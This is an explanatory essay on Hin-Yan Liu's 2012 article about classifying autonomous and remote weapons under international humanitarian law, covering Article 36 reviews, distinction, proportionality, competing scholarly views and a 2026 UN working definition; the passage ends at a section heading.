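# Hin-Yan Liu's 2012 article on autonomous and remote weapons under the law of war

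## The 2012 article and the law of war it builds on

In *Categorization and legality of autonomous and remote weapons systems* (2012), the legal scholar Hin-Yan Liu examines how the law of war, or international humanitarian law (IHL), applies to armed machines with no crew on board. Some of these machines, such as the American Predator drone, have a remote human operator. Others can decide whether to use force, or strongly influence that decision. Liu says that lawyers had concentrated on whether such machines could obey the rules of war and had overlooked the prior question of how the law should classify them. The existing categories include weapons and combatants, but Liu argues that the machines fit neither, because the rules for weapons don't account for a device that helps decide whether to use violence, and the rules for combatants assume a human being. Liu concludes that IHL classifies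 these systems badly and therefore regulates them inadequately, and that this may lead to unlawful killings for which nobody is held responsible, an outcome Liu calls impunity.

Liu thinks the defect can be repaired, and that IHL could accommodate the machines if states agreed on a category for them and a way to assign responsibility for their use. In the closing pages, Liu goes further and suggests that remote and autonomous systems may together need a new category with new rules.

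At the time, Liu was a postdoctoral Max Weber Fellow at the European University Institute in Florence and also taught at New York University's campus there. Liu's earlier work dealt with private military companies, whose uncertain legal category had already led to allegations of impunity. The article presents unmanned weapons as a chance to resolve similar uncertainty before harm occurs.

The article appeared in a special issue of the *International Review of the Red Cross* on new technologies and warfare, which also carried papers by the philosopher Peter Asaro and the roboticist Noel Sharkey. The issue is dated mid-2012, but Liu cites material from as late as November 2012, including a Human Rights Watch report against "killer robots". Cambridge University Press put the article online on 24 June 2013. Its direct influence has been modest, and the publisher's page lists 23 citations. It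 is notable more for how early it connected three problems that lawyers and diplomats usually treat separately.

### Who and what the law protects

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *What is international humanitarian law?* (2022), describes international humanitarian law (IHL) as a set of rules that limits the effects of armed conflict for humanitarian reasons. The rules protect people who are not, or are no longer, taking part in the fighting, and they restrict how the parties may fight. A separate body of law governs whether a state may go to war. Under the United Nations Charter, a state may use force against another only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorization. IHL applies whether or not the use of force was lawful, so an invader and a defender have the same duties under it once fighting begins.

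Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the 1949 Geneva Conventions. Many of them are also customary law, which arises when states consistently follow a practice and regard it as a legal duty. Custom matters because some military powers, including the United States and Israel, never joined the Protocol. In cases that no treaty covers, a provision called the Martens clause keeps people under the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and the demands of public conscience. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* that states and experts disagree about whether the clause is a source of law in its own right or moral guidance.

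The Protocol divides people into two main groups. Combatants are members of a party's armed forces, apart from medical staff and chaplains. They have a right to take a direct part in hostilities and become prisoners of war if captured. Everyone else is a civilian. If there is doubt about a person's status, an attacker must presume that the person is a civilian. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Combatants gain protection when they surrender, are captured, or are too badly wounded to fight.

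These definitions show why combatant status fits a machine poorly. The status combines permissions, protections and duties, and most of these, such as those on surrender, captivity and trial for war crimes, have no obvious meaning for equipment.

### One strike under four rules

Suppose a commander orders a drone crew to fire one missile at a truck full of ammunition parked beside a busy market. Four rules apply, each concerning something different.

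The ban on unnecessary suffering protects enemy soldiers by forbidding weapons that by their nature injure them more than any military purpose requires. States have also banned particular weapons by treaty, such as those that wound mainly with fragments X-rays cannot detect. A missile with such a warhead would be unlawful even if its target were a truck in a desert with no civilians nearby.

The rule of distinction governs what the crew may aim at. The truck is a lawful target because it contributes to the enemy's military action and destroying it brings a definite advantage, but the crew may not target the market or the people in it. A weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military target breaks this rule by its nature.

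Proportionality concerns the shoppers whom the crew may kill without aiming at them. Their deaths do not automatically make the strike unlawful. The commander must weigh the expected civilian harm against the concrete military advantage, and must hold fire if the harm would be excessive. There is no formula for weighing them. Expected harm that is excessive for destroying a single truck might not be excessive for destroying a rocket battery about to shell a city. The test depends on what the commander could expect before the strike, so the number of civilians actually killed does not settle whether the strike was lawful.

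Precautions in attack are duties of care. Those who plan the strike must do what is feasible to verify that the truck really carries ammunition. They must choose the weapon and the moment that will spare civilians most, and warn civilians where circumstances permit. If a school bus pulls up beside the truck and it becomes apparent that the expected harm to civilians is now excessive, they must cancel or suspend the attack.

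A strike can pass one of these tests and fail another. If the market empties at dusk and the truck will still be there, a strike at noon may be proportionate but still unlawful, because the commander could have avoided the deaths by waiting until dusk, without losing any military advantage.

Boulanin and colleagues separate weapons law, which determines whether a weapon is unlawful in itself, from targeting law, which governs each use of a lawful one. The missile's design falls under weapons law, and the choice to fire it at noon or dusk falls under targeting law. Much of the difficulty with autonomous machines comes from targeting law, because it requires judgements about a particular place and time. Boulanin and colleagues observe that the people who set up and launch an autonomous weapon may not know the exact target, location or timing of the force it applies.

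### The duty to review new weapons

The four rules apply to the strike itself, while Article 36 of Additional Protocol I applies years earlier, in peacetime as well as in war. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to "determine whether its employment would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by the Protocol or by any other international rule that binds that state.

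The Protocol does not define "weapon", "means" or "method", so lawyers rely on military manuals and commentary. Liu adopts a distinction from a working group of the US Department of Defense, which defines a weapon as a device intended to injure, damage, destroy or disable people or property, and a weapons system as the weapon together with the components it needs to operate. The ICRC treats means as the tools of war and methods as the ways armed forces use them. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, notes that older writing often equated means with weapons. Current usage treats "means" as a separate category for equipment that is not a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack, such as a mine-clearing vehicle, an example Liu repeats from the military lawyer Justin McClelland. A method is a general pattern of use, such as high-altitude bombing,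 rather than one soldier's conduct on one day.

The ICRC's *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I* reproduces guidance from 2006 on how to conduct a weapons review. A state that makes its own weapons should review a design at the concept stage, again as prototypes develop, and in any case before it signs a production contract. A state that buys a weapon must carry out its own review and cannot rely on the seller's opinion. A weapon that has passed review needs another if someone later modifies it.

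The reviewers first look for a treaty or customary rule against the weapon. If they find none, they apply the general rules, including those on indiscriminate attacks and proportionality. They assess only the weapon's normal or expected use, since soldiers could misuse almost any weapon. They may approve a weapon with restrictions. For example, a munition with a very wide blast might be lawful in open country but not in a town, and the military would then include that restriction in its operating procedures.

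In the truck example, the reviewers would have examined the missile and its expected use long before anyone knew of the market. Their approval would show that the missile can be used lawfully, but the commander would still have to decide whether this particular strike is lawful.

Buchan writes that over 170 states are party to the Protocol, but cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to carry out the reviews Article 36 requires. The true number may be higher, because states tend to review weapons in secret and have no duty to publish their findings. The United States and Israel conduct reviews without being parties, but the United States does so as a matter of policy and expressly denies that Article 36 reflects customary law.

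According to the ICRC, the duty to assess new weapons arguably falls on every state, since a state that may not use illegal weapons has to find out which ones are illegal. Buchan agrees in part, holding that the general duty to respect and ensure respect for IHL obliges every state to check a weapon before fielding it. That duty is narrower than Article 36, which also covers research and development and requires weapons to be checked against the whole of international law.

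Liu takes the 2012 article's vocabulary and framework from Article 36, which is why classification matters so much to the argument. The treaty requires review only of weapons, means and methods of warfare, so a device that falls outside all three needs no review under it. If reviewers treat a drone and its missile as two familiar items, each already approved, they may never examine what the combination allows an army to do.

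### The machines and pressures Liu saw

The armed machines of 2012 were, in Liu's words, "more remote than autonomous". Operators flew the Predator and the larger Reaper drones remotely, and press reports attributed more than 700 deaths in Pakistan to drone strikes in the eighteen months to June 2010. Two ground robots, the PackBot and the armed TALON SWORDS, also had no autonomy. The main exception among Liu's examples was the SGR-A1, a sentry robot made by the South Korean firm Samsung Techwin. It could use lethal or non-lethal force with or without a human decision.

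Liu regards strictly remote control as fairly unproblematic in law, since a person remains in full control and can answer for the result, but objects to a system that takes part in deciding whether to inflict violence when nobody can hold the system itself responsible. The objection is not to the capacity to kill without an operator as such, which mines also have.

Liu cites American legislation as evidence that this shift was lasting. The defence authorization act for fiscal year 2001 set a goal of making one-third of the deep-strike aircraft fleet unmanned by 2010 and one-third of operational ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. The act for fiscal year 2007 established a preference for unmanned systems in new programmes, so officials who wanted a crewed system had to certify that an unmanned one could not meet the requirements. The Department of Defense followed with a 25-year plan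 for unmanned systems.

This evidence supports a narrower claim than Liu draws from it. In the 2001 provision, Congress asked for "unmanned, remotely controlled technology", which means machines without crews, not machines that make decisions. The case for a drift towards autonomy rests more on a point Liu takes from Armin Krishnan, who wrote a 2009 book on military robots. If software handles even the basic tasks of flying or driving, one person can control several machines at once. As the operator takes on more machines, they have less attention for each, and more of the work passes to the software without anyone setting out to build an autonomous weapon.

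Liu also lists other incentives. Supporters expected unmanned systems to cost less to build and run, to make up for falling recruitment and shrinking Western defence budgets, and to keep soldiers out of danger. Fewer casualties could also weaken public resistance to sending forces abroad. The roboticist Ronald Arkin expected machines to process more information and react faster than soldiers, and suggested that they might also monitor everyone's conduct on the battlefield and report violations. At least twenty countries already had significant military robotics programmes, and Iran and China had recently displayed new drones. Liu concludes from this spread that states would find it harder to correct bad or missing rules once many of them owned the machines.

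The dispute over the article concerns three questions. The first is whether an armed machine is legally a weapon, something close to a combatant, or a new kind of thing. The second is whether existing IHL is enough if properly applied, or whether states need new rules. The third is who is responsible when such a machine causes unlawful harm. Liu traces much of the difficulty with the second and third questions to the first, but a reader can accept only part of this argument. For example, someone who thinks an autonomous drone is plainly a weapon can still doubt that any court could convict a person for what it does.

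## Whether armed machines are weapons, combatants or something new

### Two classes where the Red Cross had three

Liu sorts armed unmanned systems by the control people have over them. A person directly controls a remote weapons system from a distance, while an autonomous weapons system departs from direct human control. Later in the article, Liu draws the distinction differently, treating a system as autonomous if it can decide whether to inflict violence or can "significantly influence the decision".

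A machine can count as autonomous under a test of influence but not under a test of control. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's automated Aegis system had marked the plane as an "assumed enemy", and the crew then authorized the launch. The crew kept direct control of the launch, so Aegis was not autonomous under the test of control. But if its label swayed the crew, Aegis significantly influenced the decision to fire and was autonomous under the test of influence.

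In 2011 the ICRC divided weapons systems into three classes: remote controlled, automated and autonomous. Liu cites this scheme but keeps only two classes, to stress the break with direct control. This loses the separate automated class, which is useful because a machine can act without an operator and still do only one predictable thing. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2018) gives the example of a sentry gun that fires when someone trips a wire. The gun acts alone, but it responds to a preset trigger rather than selecting a target. Crootof defines an autonomous system as one that can select and engage targets independently, based on conclusions it derives from the information it gathers and on preprogrammed constraints.

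The difference matters to weapons reviewers. A reviewer can learn what the tripwire gun will do by examining the trigger, then consider who is likely to walk into the wire. An autonomous system's actions depend partly on its surroundings, so Crootof thinks reviewers would have to test it in many real and simulated settings and clear it only for similar ones. Liu's scheme has no obvious place for the tripwire gun, because nobody controls it remotely and, like a mine, it makes no decisions.

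Crootof also defines a semi-autonomous class, in which software helps to find or attack a target but a person must still act before the machine can do both. Most drones in operation in 2018 belonged to this class. Liu's "remote" class overlaps with it but also includes other systems. Liu writes that the human supervisor of some remote systems can only suspend or abort an attack once the machine is on its way. Crootof would call such a system autonomous if it picked its own target.

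### The steps to a "novel common category"

In Liu's account, every earlier weapon, from the arrow to the ballistic missile, was a passive tool that a person used directly. Liu gives two reasons for thinking the new machines are different.

One answer is that armed machines are platforms. A mine or a cruise missile does the damage itself, while an armed drone carries the missile that does it. For this reason, Liu calls the drone an "intermediary platform" and concludes that it is not strictly a weapon. Liu therefore wants reviewers to examine the drone and missile together.

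The other reason is that some of the machines take part in the decision to use force. They filter information, draw conclusions from it, and may then choose an action. Tools don't do this, and Liu thinks that doing so moves a machine from the category of passive equipment towards that of active combatant.

Liu uses a definition from the German military manual to show how close the machine comes to being a combatant. The manual defines combatants as persons who may take a direct part in hostilities, which means having an indispensable function in the use of a weapon or weapon system. Without the word "persons", the definition could cover a machine that aims and fires a gun. Some scholars had already begun to write of "robot soldiers", while others writing in the same journal issue treated the machines as weapons.

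But Liu declines to argue that autonomous systems are combatants, because the implications for IHL would be too profound. The word "persons" also matters, because the law protects combatants out of concern for human beings, and Liu accepts that this implies the exclusion of machines. Liu makes the comparison with combatants only to question the label "weapon", and does so again by remarking that a soldier can surrender to an enemy but not to the enemy's equipment.

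Liu then offers two remedies that are in tension. In the middle of the article, Liu reads "means" and "methods" of warfare as a single broad phrase and extends it to remote and autonomous systems, so that Article 36 requires states to review them. In the conclusion, Liu says that stretching the existing categories in this way may be inappropriate and that the machines may need "a novel common category" with new rules. The broad reading could be a stopgap until states agree on the new category, though Liu does not say so.

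### Trying the argument on real machines

The Predator is the clearest case of a platform. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, quoted by Liu, wrote in 2008 that US military lawyers first approved the aircraft for surveillance. When the military later armed it with Hellfire missiles, the lawyers held that the combination needed no review because they had already approved each. Liu presents this as a warning, but concedes in a footnote that the lack of a combined review may not have been a problem for the Predator. A person flew the aircraft and fired the missile, so the combination may not have changed the means and methods of warfare much.

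If that is right, a machine does not fall outside the existing categories just because it is a platform. A crewed bomber is also a platform, carrying weapons that lawyers review separately, and nobody thinks it needs its own category. The law treats the bomber as equipment and its crew as combatants. A remotely flown drone fits the same arrangement, though its crew sits elsewhere.

The SGR-A1 sentry robot fits Liu's account better, since Liu describes it as able to use force without a human decision. Crootof, more cautiously, writes that the robot "allegedly" has a fully autonomous setting. South Korea maintains that it uses the robot only with a human operator, to watch the border zone with the North, where little changes from day to day. The article's best example is therefore a machine that could decide to use force but, by South Korea's account, never does. Liu does not discuss whether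 the law should classify a machine by what it can do or by how its owner uses it.

One-way attack drones are the hardest case for the platform argument because they carry their warheads into the target and do not return. Liu mentions an American one, the Switchblade, and concedes that the system is itself the weapon. The concession comes in a passage on unnecessary suffering, where Liu treats the Switchblade as an exception and does not discuss how it affects classification. But the distinction between platform and weapon disappears for this whole type of drone. Such a drone looks much like a cruise missile, which Liu counts as a weapon that does its damage directly.

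A 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned certain ground-launched cruise missiles, and American officials had to consider whether the ban covered armed drones. They concluded that it generally did not, partly because drones return to base. According to Liu, however, the United States gave up plans to deploy the Harpy, an Israeli drone, for fear of violating the treaty. The Harpy finds and destroys enemy radar transmitters without an operator choosing each one, and Crootof lists it as an autonomous weapon already in service. By Liu's reasoning, the Harpy is a weapon because it does the damage itself, but its ability to select targets also makes it more than a weapon.

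A one-way drone that guides itself only at the end of its flight is autonomous on the test of control but not on the test of influence. The operator sees a tank on a video feed and marks it, and software steers the drone for the last stretch in case jamming cuts the radio link. Direct human control ends before the impact, but the operator has already decided what to attack and the software only carries out that decision. Crootof classes most "fire and forget" missiles, which work in a similar way, as semi-autonomous, and the drone raises no problem of classification that they don't. If the software could abandon the marked tank and pick another vehicle, the drone would belong with the Harpy, even though the two versions of the drone might look identical.

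The platform argument adds little to Liu's case for a new category when applied to the Predator, and it fails for the Switchblade. The case therefore depends on the machine's part in the decision.

### Two tensions in the proposal

Liu regards strictly remote systems as legally unproblematic, yet the article's conclusion places both remote and autonomous systems in the proposed category. Liu's broad use of "remote" partly explains this. If the term covers machines whose supervisors can only call off an attack, some remote systems do raise the problem of machine decisions. But most later writers would call those systems autonomous, and if they were reclassified, the remote class would contain only machines that Liu regards as unproblematic.

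Another possible reason to include remote systems is that they change how armies fight. Liu argues that once drones had become inseparable from campaigns of targeted killing, states should have reviewed them again, because their normal use was no longer what the first reviewers had in mind. This is a serious point about review, but it concerns a method of warfare, which Article 36 already covers, and gives no reason to think that the drone itself is a new kind of thing.

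The definitions create the other tension. Liu adopts an American definition of a weapons system that includes a weapon's components, "including new, advanced or emerging technologies". An armed drone is therefore plainly a weapons system, as Liu says. An Australian definition that Liu also quotes goes further and counts weapon systems and targeting devices as weapons. So even if a drone is not a weapon in the narrow sense, it still falls under a wider term that lawyers already use. Liu can reply that the wider term was made for components that do not help to choose the target. That may be correct, but the argument again depends on the targeting decision rather than the platform.

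### Replies that keep the law addressed to people

The legal scholars Marco Sassòli and Tim McFarland reject the idea that a machine can move towards the status of a combatant, because they hold that IHL addresses human beings, however complex their equipment becomes. On this view, a combatant is a person with rights and duties and a weapon is a thing that person uses, so there is no intermediate category for a machine to occupy. Better software changes what a weapon can do but does not give it legal duties.

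On this view, the duty to tell a soldier from a farmer falls on the commander who switches on the SGR-A1's autonomous setting, never on the robot. The commander must judge whether the robot can be relied on in that place and at that time. If the commander cannot judge this, the law forbids the attack. The word "decide" therefore describes how the software works and does not determine the robot's legal status.

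This is a convincing answer on classification, and Liu comes close to accepting it by refusing to call machines combatants. It leaves open whether commanders can in practice know enough about such a machine to carry out their duties, and a new category would not give them that knowledge either.

### Crootof on the limits of analogy

Crootof agrees with Liu that neither "weapon" nor "combatant" is an adequate category for armed machines. Liu reaches this conclusion by asking what the machines are, while Crootof examines how lawyers reason about them by comparing them to familiar things, and finds that the choice of comparison can settle a legal question before anyone has argued it.

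Crootof's main example is the rule of distinction. A weapon meets the rule if people can use it in a way that separates soldiers from civilians, and many autonomous systems pass this test. A combatant must be able to tell soldiers from civilians, and in 2018, when Crootof wrote, no autonomous system could do this the way a soldier is expected to. The same machine is therefore lawful to deploy if it is compared to a weapon and unlawful if it is compared to a combatant.

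Crootof observes that both sides in the debate over a ban treat the machines as soldiers or as weapons when it suits their argument. Supporters describe killer robots that cannot follow the rules of targeting or show mercy, as though they were soldiers, and then cite treaties against particular weapons as evidence that a ban could work. Opponents compare the machines to other lawful weapons, and then claim that they would behave better than soldiers because they do not get tired or want revenge.

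Treating an armed machine as a weapon or a combatant also brings in rules that do not suit it. Reviewers approve a weapon on the assumption that it will stay roughly the same, but a system that learns in the field may change after approval. The law controls combatants through training and the threat of punishment. Training relies on a soldier's common sense and basic morality, and punishment cannot deter a machine.

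Crootof makes two less common comparisons, with child soldiers and with animals used in war. Both can act unpredictably, and neither can form the intent that a war crime requires. But states prohibit the use of child soldiers to protect children, a reason that doesn't apply to robots, and there is hardly any law on animals in combat. All four comparisons also imply a single physical body, but an autonomous system could be malicious software or a network of sensors and robots.

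Crootof's argument is stronger than Liu's in one respect, because it does not depend on showing that the machines fall outside the category of weapons. Crootof says that they are weapons, "but weapons that may take independent actions", and that weapons law can govern most of those now in use. Crootof wants additional law for the issues that existing rules handle badly, and this law need not begin with a new category. Crootof points out that a self-driving truck can sensibly count as a vehicle for the purpose of speed limits, and as a driver or employee for deciding who pays after a crash. Armed machines could likewise be classified differently for different purposes, an option that Liu does not consider.

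### The working definition of 2026

States discuss autonomous weapons in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty. On 4 September 2026, the group adopted a report that describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as "a combination of one or more weapons and ..." that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life as a result, without intervention by a human operator. The legal scholar Aurel Sari examines this wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

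The description counts the drone, the missile and the software together, which removes the gap Liu saw between platform and weapon. It also classes the machine as a weapon. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), stated that IHL imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines", which is the position of Sassòli and McFarland. The same draft called on states to carry out legal reviews of these systems. The description applies only to machines that can act without an operator's intervention, so it excludes strictly remote systems. States have in effect defined a special class of weapons system by its autonomy and have not adopted Liu's common category.

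They did, however, answer the question that the SGR-A1 raises. According to a United Nations transcript of the group's meeting, the chair put on record that the description depends on what a system can do, not on its designers' purpose or its primary function, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on those criteria. A sentry robot with a working autonomous setting would therefore fall under the description even if its owner always kept an operator at the controls. So would a remotely flown drone with an unused mode for finding and attacking people by itself. This meets part of Liu's concern about remote systems, since the description covers those that could become autonomous at the press of a switch, without including every drone with a pilot on the ground.

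The chair also said that personnel who pick out a particular enemy formation have determined the targets themselves, whereas a system falls within the description if they give it a class of targets, such as tanks, and it determines which ones to attack. The drone that steers itself into a tank its operator has marked seems to fall outside the description, unless it could also find a tank on its own.

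The wording was adopted by consensus, but its meaning is not fully settled. The 2025 draft required a "functionally integrated combination", which Sari reads as limiting the system to the parts the weapon needs to work. On that reading, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery is not part of the system, because the battery can fire without it. The chair said that "operating together" conveys the same meaning. Sari doubts this, because sensors, software and weapons in a network can work together loosely and exchange roles during an operation, so nobody can say in advance which of them make up the system. Equipment that is neither a weapon nor a means of warfare might then need review under Article 36 merely because it could supply data to an autonomous weapon. The description binds no state for now. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)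 reports that in November 2026 the treaty's members agreed to further talks without a firm commitment to restrict such weapons.

### Liu's turn to networks and systems

In the 2012 article, Liu praised the American definition of a weapons system for excluding surveillance platforms, which use no force. On the same page, Liu warned that strict divisions between armed and unarmed systems might become untenable as military thinking turned to networks and swarms. Liu did not resolve the conflict between these remarks, and the article's proposed category was still for individual machines.

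By 2019 Liu thought that the legal debate had stagnated, mainly because it concentrated on autonomy. Lawyers who treat autonomy as the defining feature of these weapons end up with something halfway between an agent and an object, and then argue about control, liability and whether the machine can comply with the law. Liu's own 2012 argument fits this description. Liu now proposed looking at the same technology as networks and as systems, and suggested that the problems of autonomy were the easiest of the three sets because lawyers can at least state them in legal terms. Liu saw no ready legal or regulatory answer to the questions that networks and systems raise.

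Suppose that one drone photographs a truck, software on a server identifies it as a military target, and a second drone fires. The first drone is unarmed, the server is far from the fighting, and the second drone did not select the target. A lawyer who examines each of them separately may find no autonomous weapon, although together they have chosen and attacked a target without an operator. The 2026 description covers this case because it refers to a combination, but this also creates the uncertain boundary that Sari describes.

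Liu's response in 2019 was also more drastic. In 2012 Liu had thought that states could repair the law, but in 2019 Liu argued that the different approaches converge on a moratorium on deploying autonomous weapons. A moratorium would give lawyers time, but they would still face the problem of classification, because states would first have to agree on which machines, or combinations of machines, it covered.

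## Whether existing law is enough to govern these systems

### Approving the parts and missing the whole

No rule of international humanitarian law bans autonomous or remote weapons as such, and Liu found no international rule that specifically regulates their use in armed conflict. Arms-control treaties might still have covered some of them, including the treaty on cruise missiles and START, a treaty on strategic arms. American officials considered whether armed drones counted as bombers under START and decided that they did not, because their range and payload were different. That leaves the general rules, which states apply when they review a weapon and again each time they use it.

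Liu bases the call for whole-system reviews on the official commentary on Additional Protocol I, under which "methods and means" include weapons in the widest sense and the way armies use them. Liu infers that a familiar missile needs a new review once an autonomous or remote system carries it, because the system changes how the army uses the missile. The lawyers who allowed the armed Predator reasoned that the missile and aircraft together needed no new review. Sharkey feared that this reasoning would let states put any lawful weapon on any robot without legal opposition.

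Reviewing a missile and a surveillance aircraft separately could easily miss problems that arise when they are used together. Lawyers reviewing the missile look at its blast and accuracy, while those reviewing the aircraft look at a machine that hurts nobody by itself. Neither group has a reason to ask whether the aircraft's camera shows enough detail to justify firing the missile at a person on the ground, or to test the software if software chooses the target.

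Liu concedes that the remotely flown Predator may not have needed a combined review of aircraft and missile. This fits awkwardly with the later claim that drones became closely tied to a new practice of targeted killing. If the armed Predator made that practice possible, then combining the aircraft and the missile did change how the United States fought, although lawyers might not have foreseen this when they first approved the combination.

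### The four tests

Liu sees little difficulty in applying the rule against unnecessary suffering to these systems. The military lawyer William Boothby considered the rule irrelevant to unmanned systems because reviewers assess the injuries a missile causes separately from the system that fires it, and Liu largely agrees. A bullet makes the same wound whether a soldier or a robot fires it. The exceptions are machines that are themselves the weapon, such as the Switchblade.

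Liu is much more pessimistic about distinction. Sharkey wrote in 2008 that no robot or artificial intelligence had the skills to tell combatants from "innocents". Liu also cites two accidents involving automated air defences and finds a "strong case" that autonomous and remote systems cannot meet the requirement, even when a human makes the final decision to strike. This goes much further than Sharkey's remark, which was about machines acting alone, and it conflicts with Liu's own view that strictly remote systems raise no special legal problem.

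Boothby expected the main legal difficulty with autonomous systems to be the duty to take precautions. He thought it could be met either by a person who monitors the attack or by limits set in advance on its time, place, target and means. Liu points out that these are very different, because the law also requires an attacker to call off a strike that turns out to be unlawful. An operator watching a screen can see a school bus arrive, but there may be nobody watching a machine working within preset limits. Boothby accepted that such a machine will probably need a human decision during the attack unless the limits stay valid throughout. Limits will probably stay valid for ten minutes over open sea, but not for ten hours over a town.

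Liu similarly concludes that, for the present, a person must be sufficiently involved in decisions about proportionality. Sharkey argued that these decisions needed human judgement because no sensor or computer could weigh civilian harm against military advantage, and nobody had an objective measure of excessive suffering. The lack of an objective measure is weak evidence against machines in particular, since human commanders don't have one either. But a commander can at least weigh the circumstances of one attack and explain the decision. Someone could also weigh the harm and advantage before launch, though that judgement would hold only while the facts stayed roughly as expected.

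Taken together, the tests support conditions on where an attack takes place, how long it lasts, and how humans are involved in it, but not a finding that the machines are illegal. Liu accepts that the machines "may not be inherently unlawful" and that the problem may lie in how armies use them.

### What the two accidents prove

Liu's most serious example is Iran Air Flight 655, the airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down. Liu reads the Aegis system's mistaken label for the aircraft as evidence of how poorly such systems distinguish threats from civilians. But the US Navy's investigation found that Aegis had correctly shown the aircraft climbing while crew members reported it descending towards the ship. The disaster shows that people under stress can misread a machine as well as trust it too much. It is poor evidence of what an autonomous weapon would have done, because a person decided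 to fire.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries classified two allied planes as Iraqi rockets and shot them down. Liu concedes in a footnote that this was friendly fire and does not fall under the rule of distinction, which protects civilians from attack. The case is still relevant to reliability, because a system that misclassifies a friendly jet as a rocket might also misclassify an airliner.

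These two notorious failures don't show how often such systems make mistakes, or whether crews without them would have made fewer. They do support the narrower point that a final human decision is a weak safeguard if the person deciding accepts whatever label the machine supplies. Liu found American courts encouraging such deference in civil aviation. In *Klein v. US* (1975), a court held that a pilot's failure to use the autopilot on landing may be evidence of a lack of due care. In *Wells v. US* (1981), another court inferred negligence partly because a pilot had switched to manual control in a crisis. A military operator who expected similar treatment would have a reason not to overrule the machine.

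### Whether machines could do better than soldiers

The roboticist Ronald Arkin expected machines to react faster than soldiers and thought they could also obey the law better. A robot can combine readings from many sensors before it fires. Its designers can program it to hold fire until it is more certain of the target, even if it risks being destroyed, which an army can hardly ask of a frightened soldier. It can carry non-lethal weapons, and it does not suffer the psychological strain that leads to some war crimes. Justin McClelland had argued more cautiously in 2003 that the lack of a person in the loop does not necessarily prevent a weapon from respecting distinction, because combined sensors may greatly improve its ability to recognize a military target.

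Sharkey answered that better sensors do not solve the problem if the computer cannot interpret what they detect. Sensors might establish that something is human, but whether the person is a civilian depends on what they are doing and why. A farmer with a rifle, for example, may be guarding sheep. Programmers would need a definition of a civilian that a computer could apply, and the computer would still need the relevant facts.

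This reply applies more strongly to attacks on people than to attacks on equipment. A warship or an enemy radar has a recognizable shape or signal, while a fighter without a uniform may look exactly like a civilian. Sharkey was also describing the technology of 2008. Software now interprets images far better, so his remark should not be taken as a permanent limit on what machines can do.

According to a 2026 ABC News report, activists say that armed drones able to strike targets independently have operated in a few conflict zones, but not on a wide scale. In The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), Nicole van Rooijen of the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots says that armies are using artificial intelligence in the targeting cycle on the battlefield. Neither report gives error rates. To settle the dispute between Arkin and Sharkey, researchers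 would have to compare how many unlawful attacks machines and soldiers would make when facing the same kind of target with the same information.

Liu accepts that Arkin may be right about performance but says that this leaves open who answers when a machine does break the law.

### Drones and targeted killing

Liu's other argument for new reviews is based on how a weapon is used rather than how it is designed. The legal scholar Nils Melzer, a former adviser to the ICRC, defines targeted killing as the premeditated killing of individually selected people who are not in the attacker's custody. By 2012 the United States had been using drones for targeted killing for years. Philip Alston, then the UN's expert on extrajudicial killing, asked the US government in June 2009 to disclose its legal basis. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, replied in March 2010 that American strikes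 complied with all applicable law, including the laws of war. Liu asks whether anyone had reviewed the drones for this use, and leaves open whether Koh was right.

Liu argues that the policy had changed the drones' "normal or expected use", which is what reviewers assess, so the original review no longer covered it.

The obvious objection is that the official commentary does not require reviewers to foresee every misuse. Liu has a good answer, because a practice that a government adopts as policy and repeats for years is no longer an unforeseen misuse. But Article 36 applies to a *new* weapon, means or method, and an old aircraft does not become a new weapon because its owner gives it another mission. Liu therefore needs to treat the killing campaign as the new method.

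The Article 36 duty would also be hard to apply to the United States, the country Liu has most in mind, because it never joined the Protocol and rejects Liu's view that the article expresses customary law.

Even a thorough second review might change little. According to the commentary, when forces use a precise weapon against civilians, the law prohibits the method rather than the weapon. Reviewers could therefore approve the drone again with conditions on its use.

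Liu thinks there is some factual basis for calling the Central Intelligence Agency's drone campaign itself unlawful. A "suspected terrorist" is legally a civilian unless the person takes a direct part in hostilities or, in a conflict with an armed group, has a continuous combat role in that group. Suspects also tend to live among other civilians, which makes proportionality harder to satisfy. The agency claimed its drones had killed no civilians, which critics strongly disputed.

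These are serious objections to the strikes, but they apply equally to strikes by crewed jets using the same intelligence. If an analyst wrongly puts a farmer on a target list, the mistake happens before anyone chooses an aircraft. Drones may make such campaigns easier to sustain because they keep pilots out of danger. That is a reason to examine the policy closely, but it isn't evidence that the machines cannot distinguish a civilian from a fighter.

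### Surrender and the civilians behind the machines

People can surrender to a remotely controlled weapon. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi soldiers effectively surrendered to an American drone, which worked because a person was watching through its camera and could understand their gesture. Liu doubts that a more autonomous system would recognize the same gesture once people paid less attention to its camera feed.

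Liu's remark that soldiers cannot surrender to equipment alone is less persuasive. The Iraqis were surrendering to the American forces, and the drone only carried the message. Somebody, or some reliable part of the system, has to receive that message in time to stop the attack. Keeping autonomous weapons away from human targets would avoid many of these cases, but a tank crew may still climb out and raise their hands while a machine is attacking the tank.

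Liu sees a different danger to civilians as more of them build, maintain and operate these systems. A factory that makes parts for both commercial and military drones may become a lawful target. Civilian operators lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, and their enemy's courts may prosecute them because they lack a combatant's right to fight. These risks arise because civilians do the work, so they apply to remotely flown drones as much as to autonomous ones.

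### Existing law, a ban, or new rules

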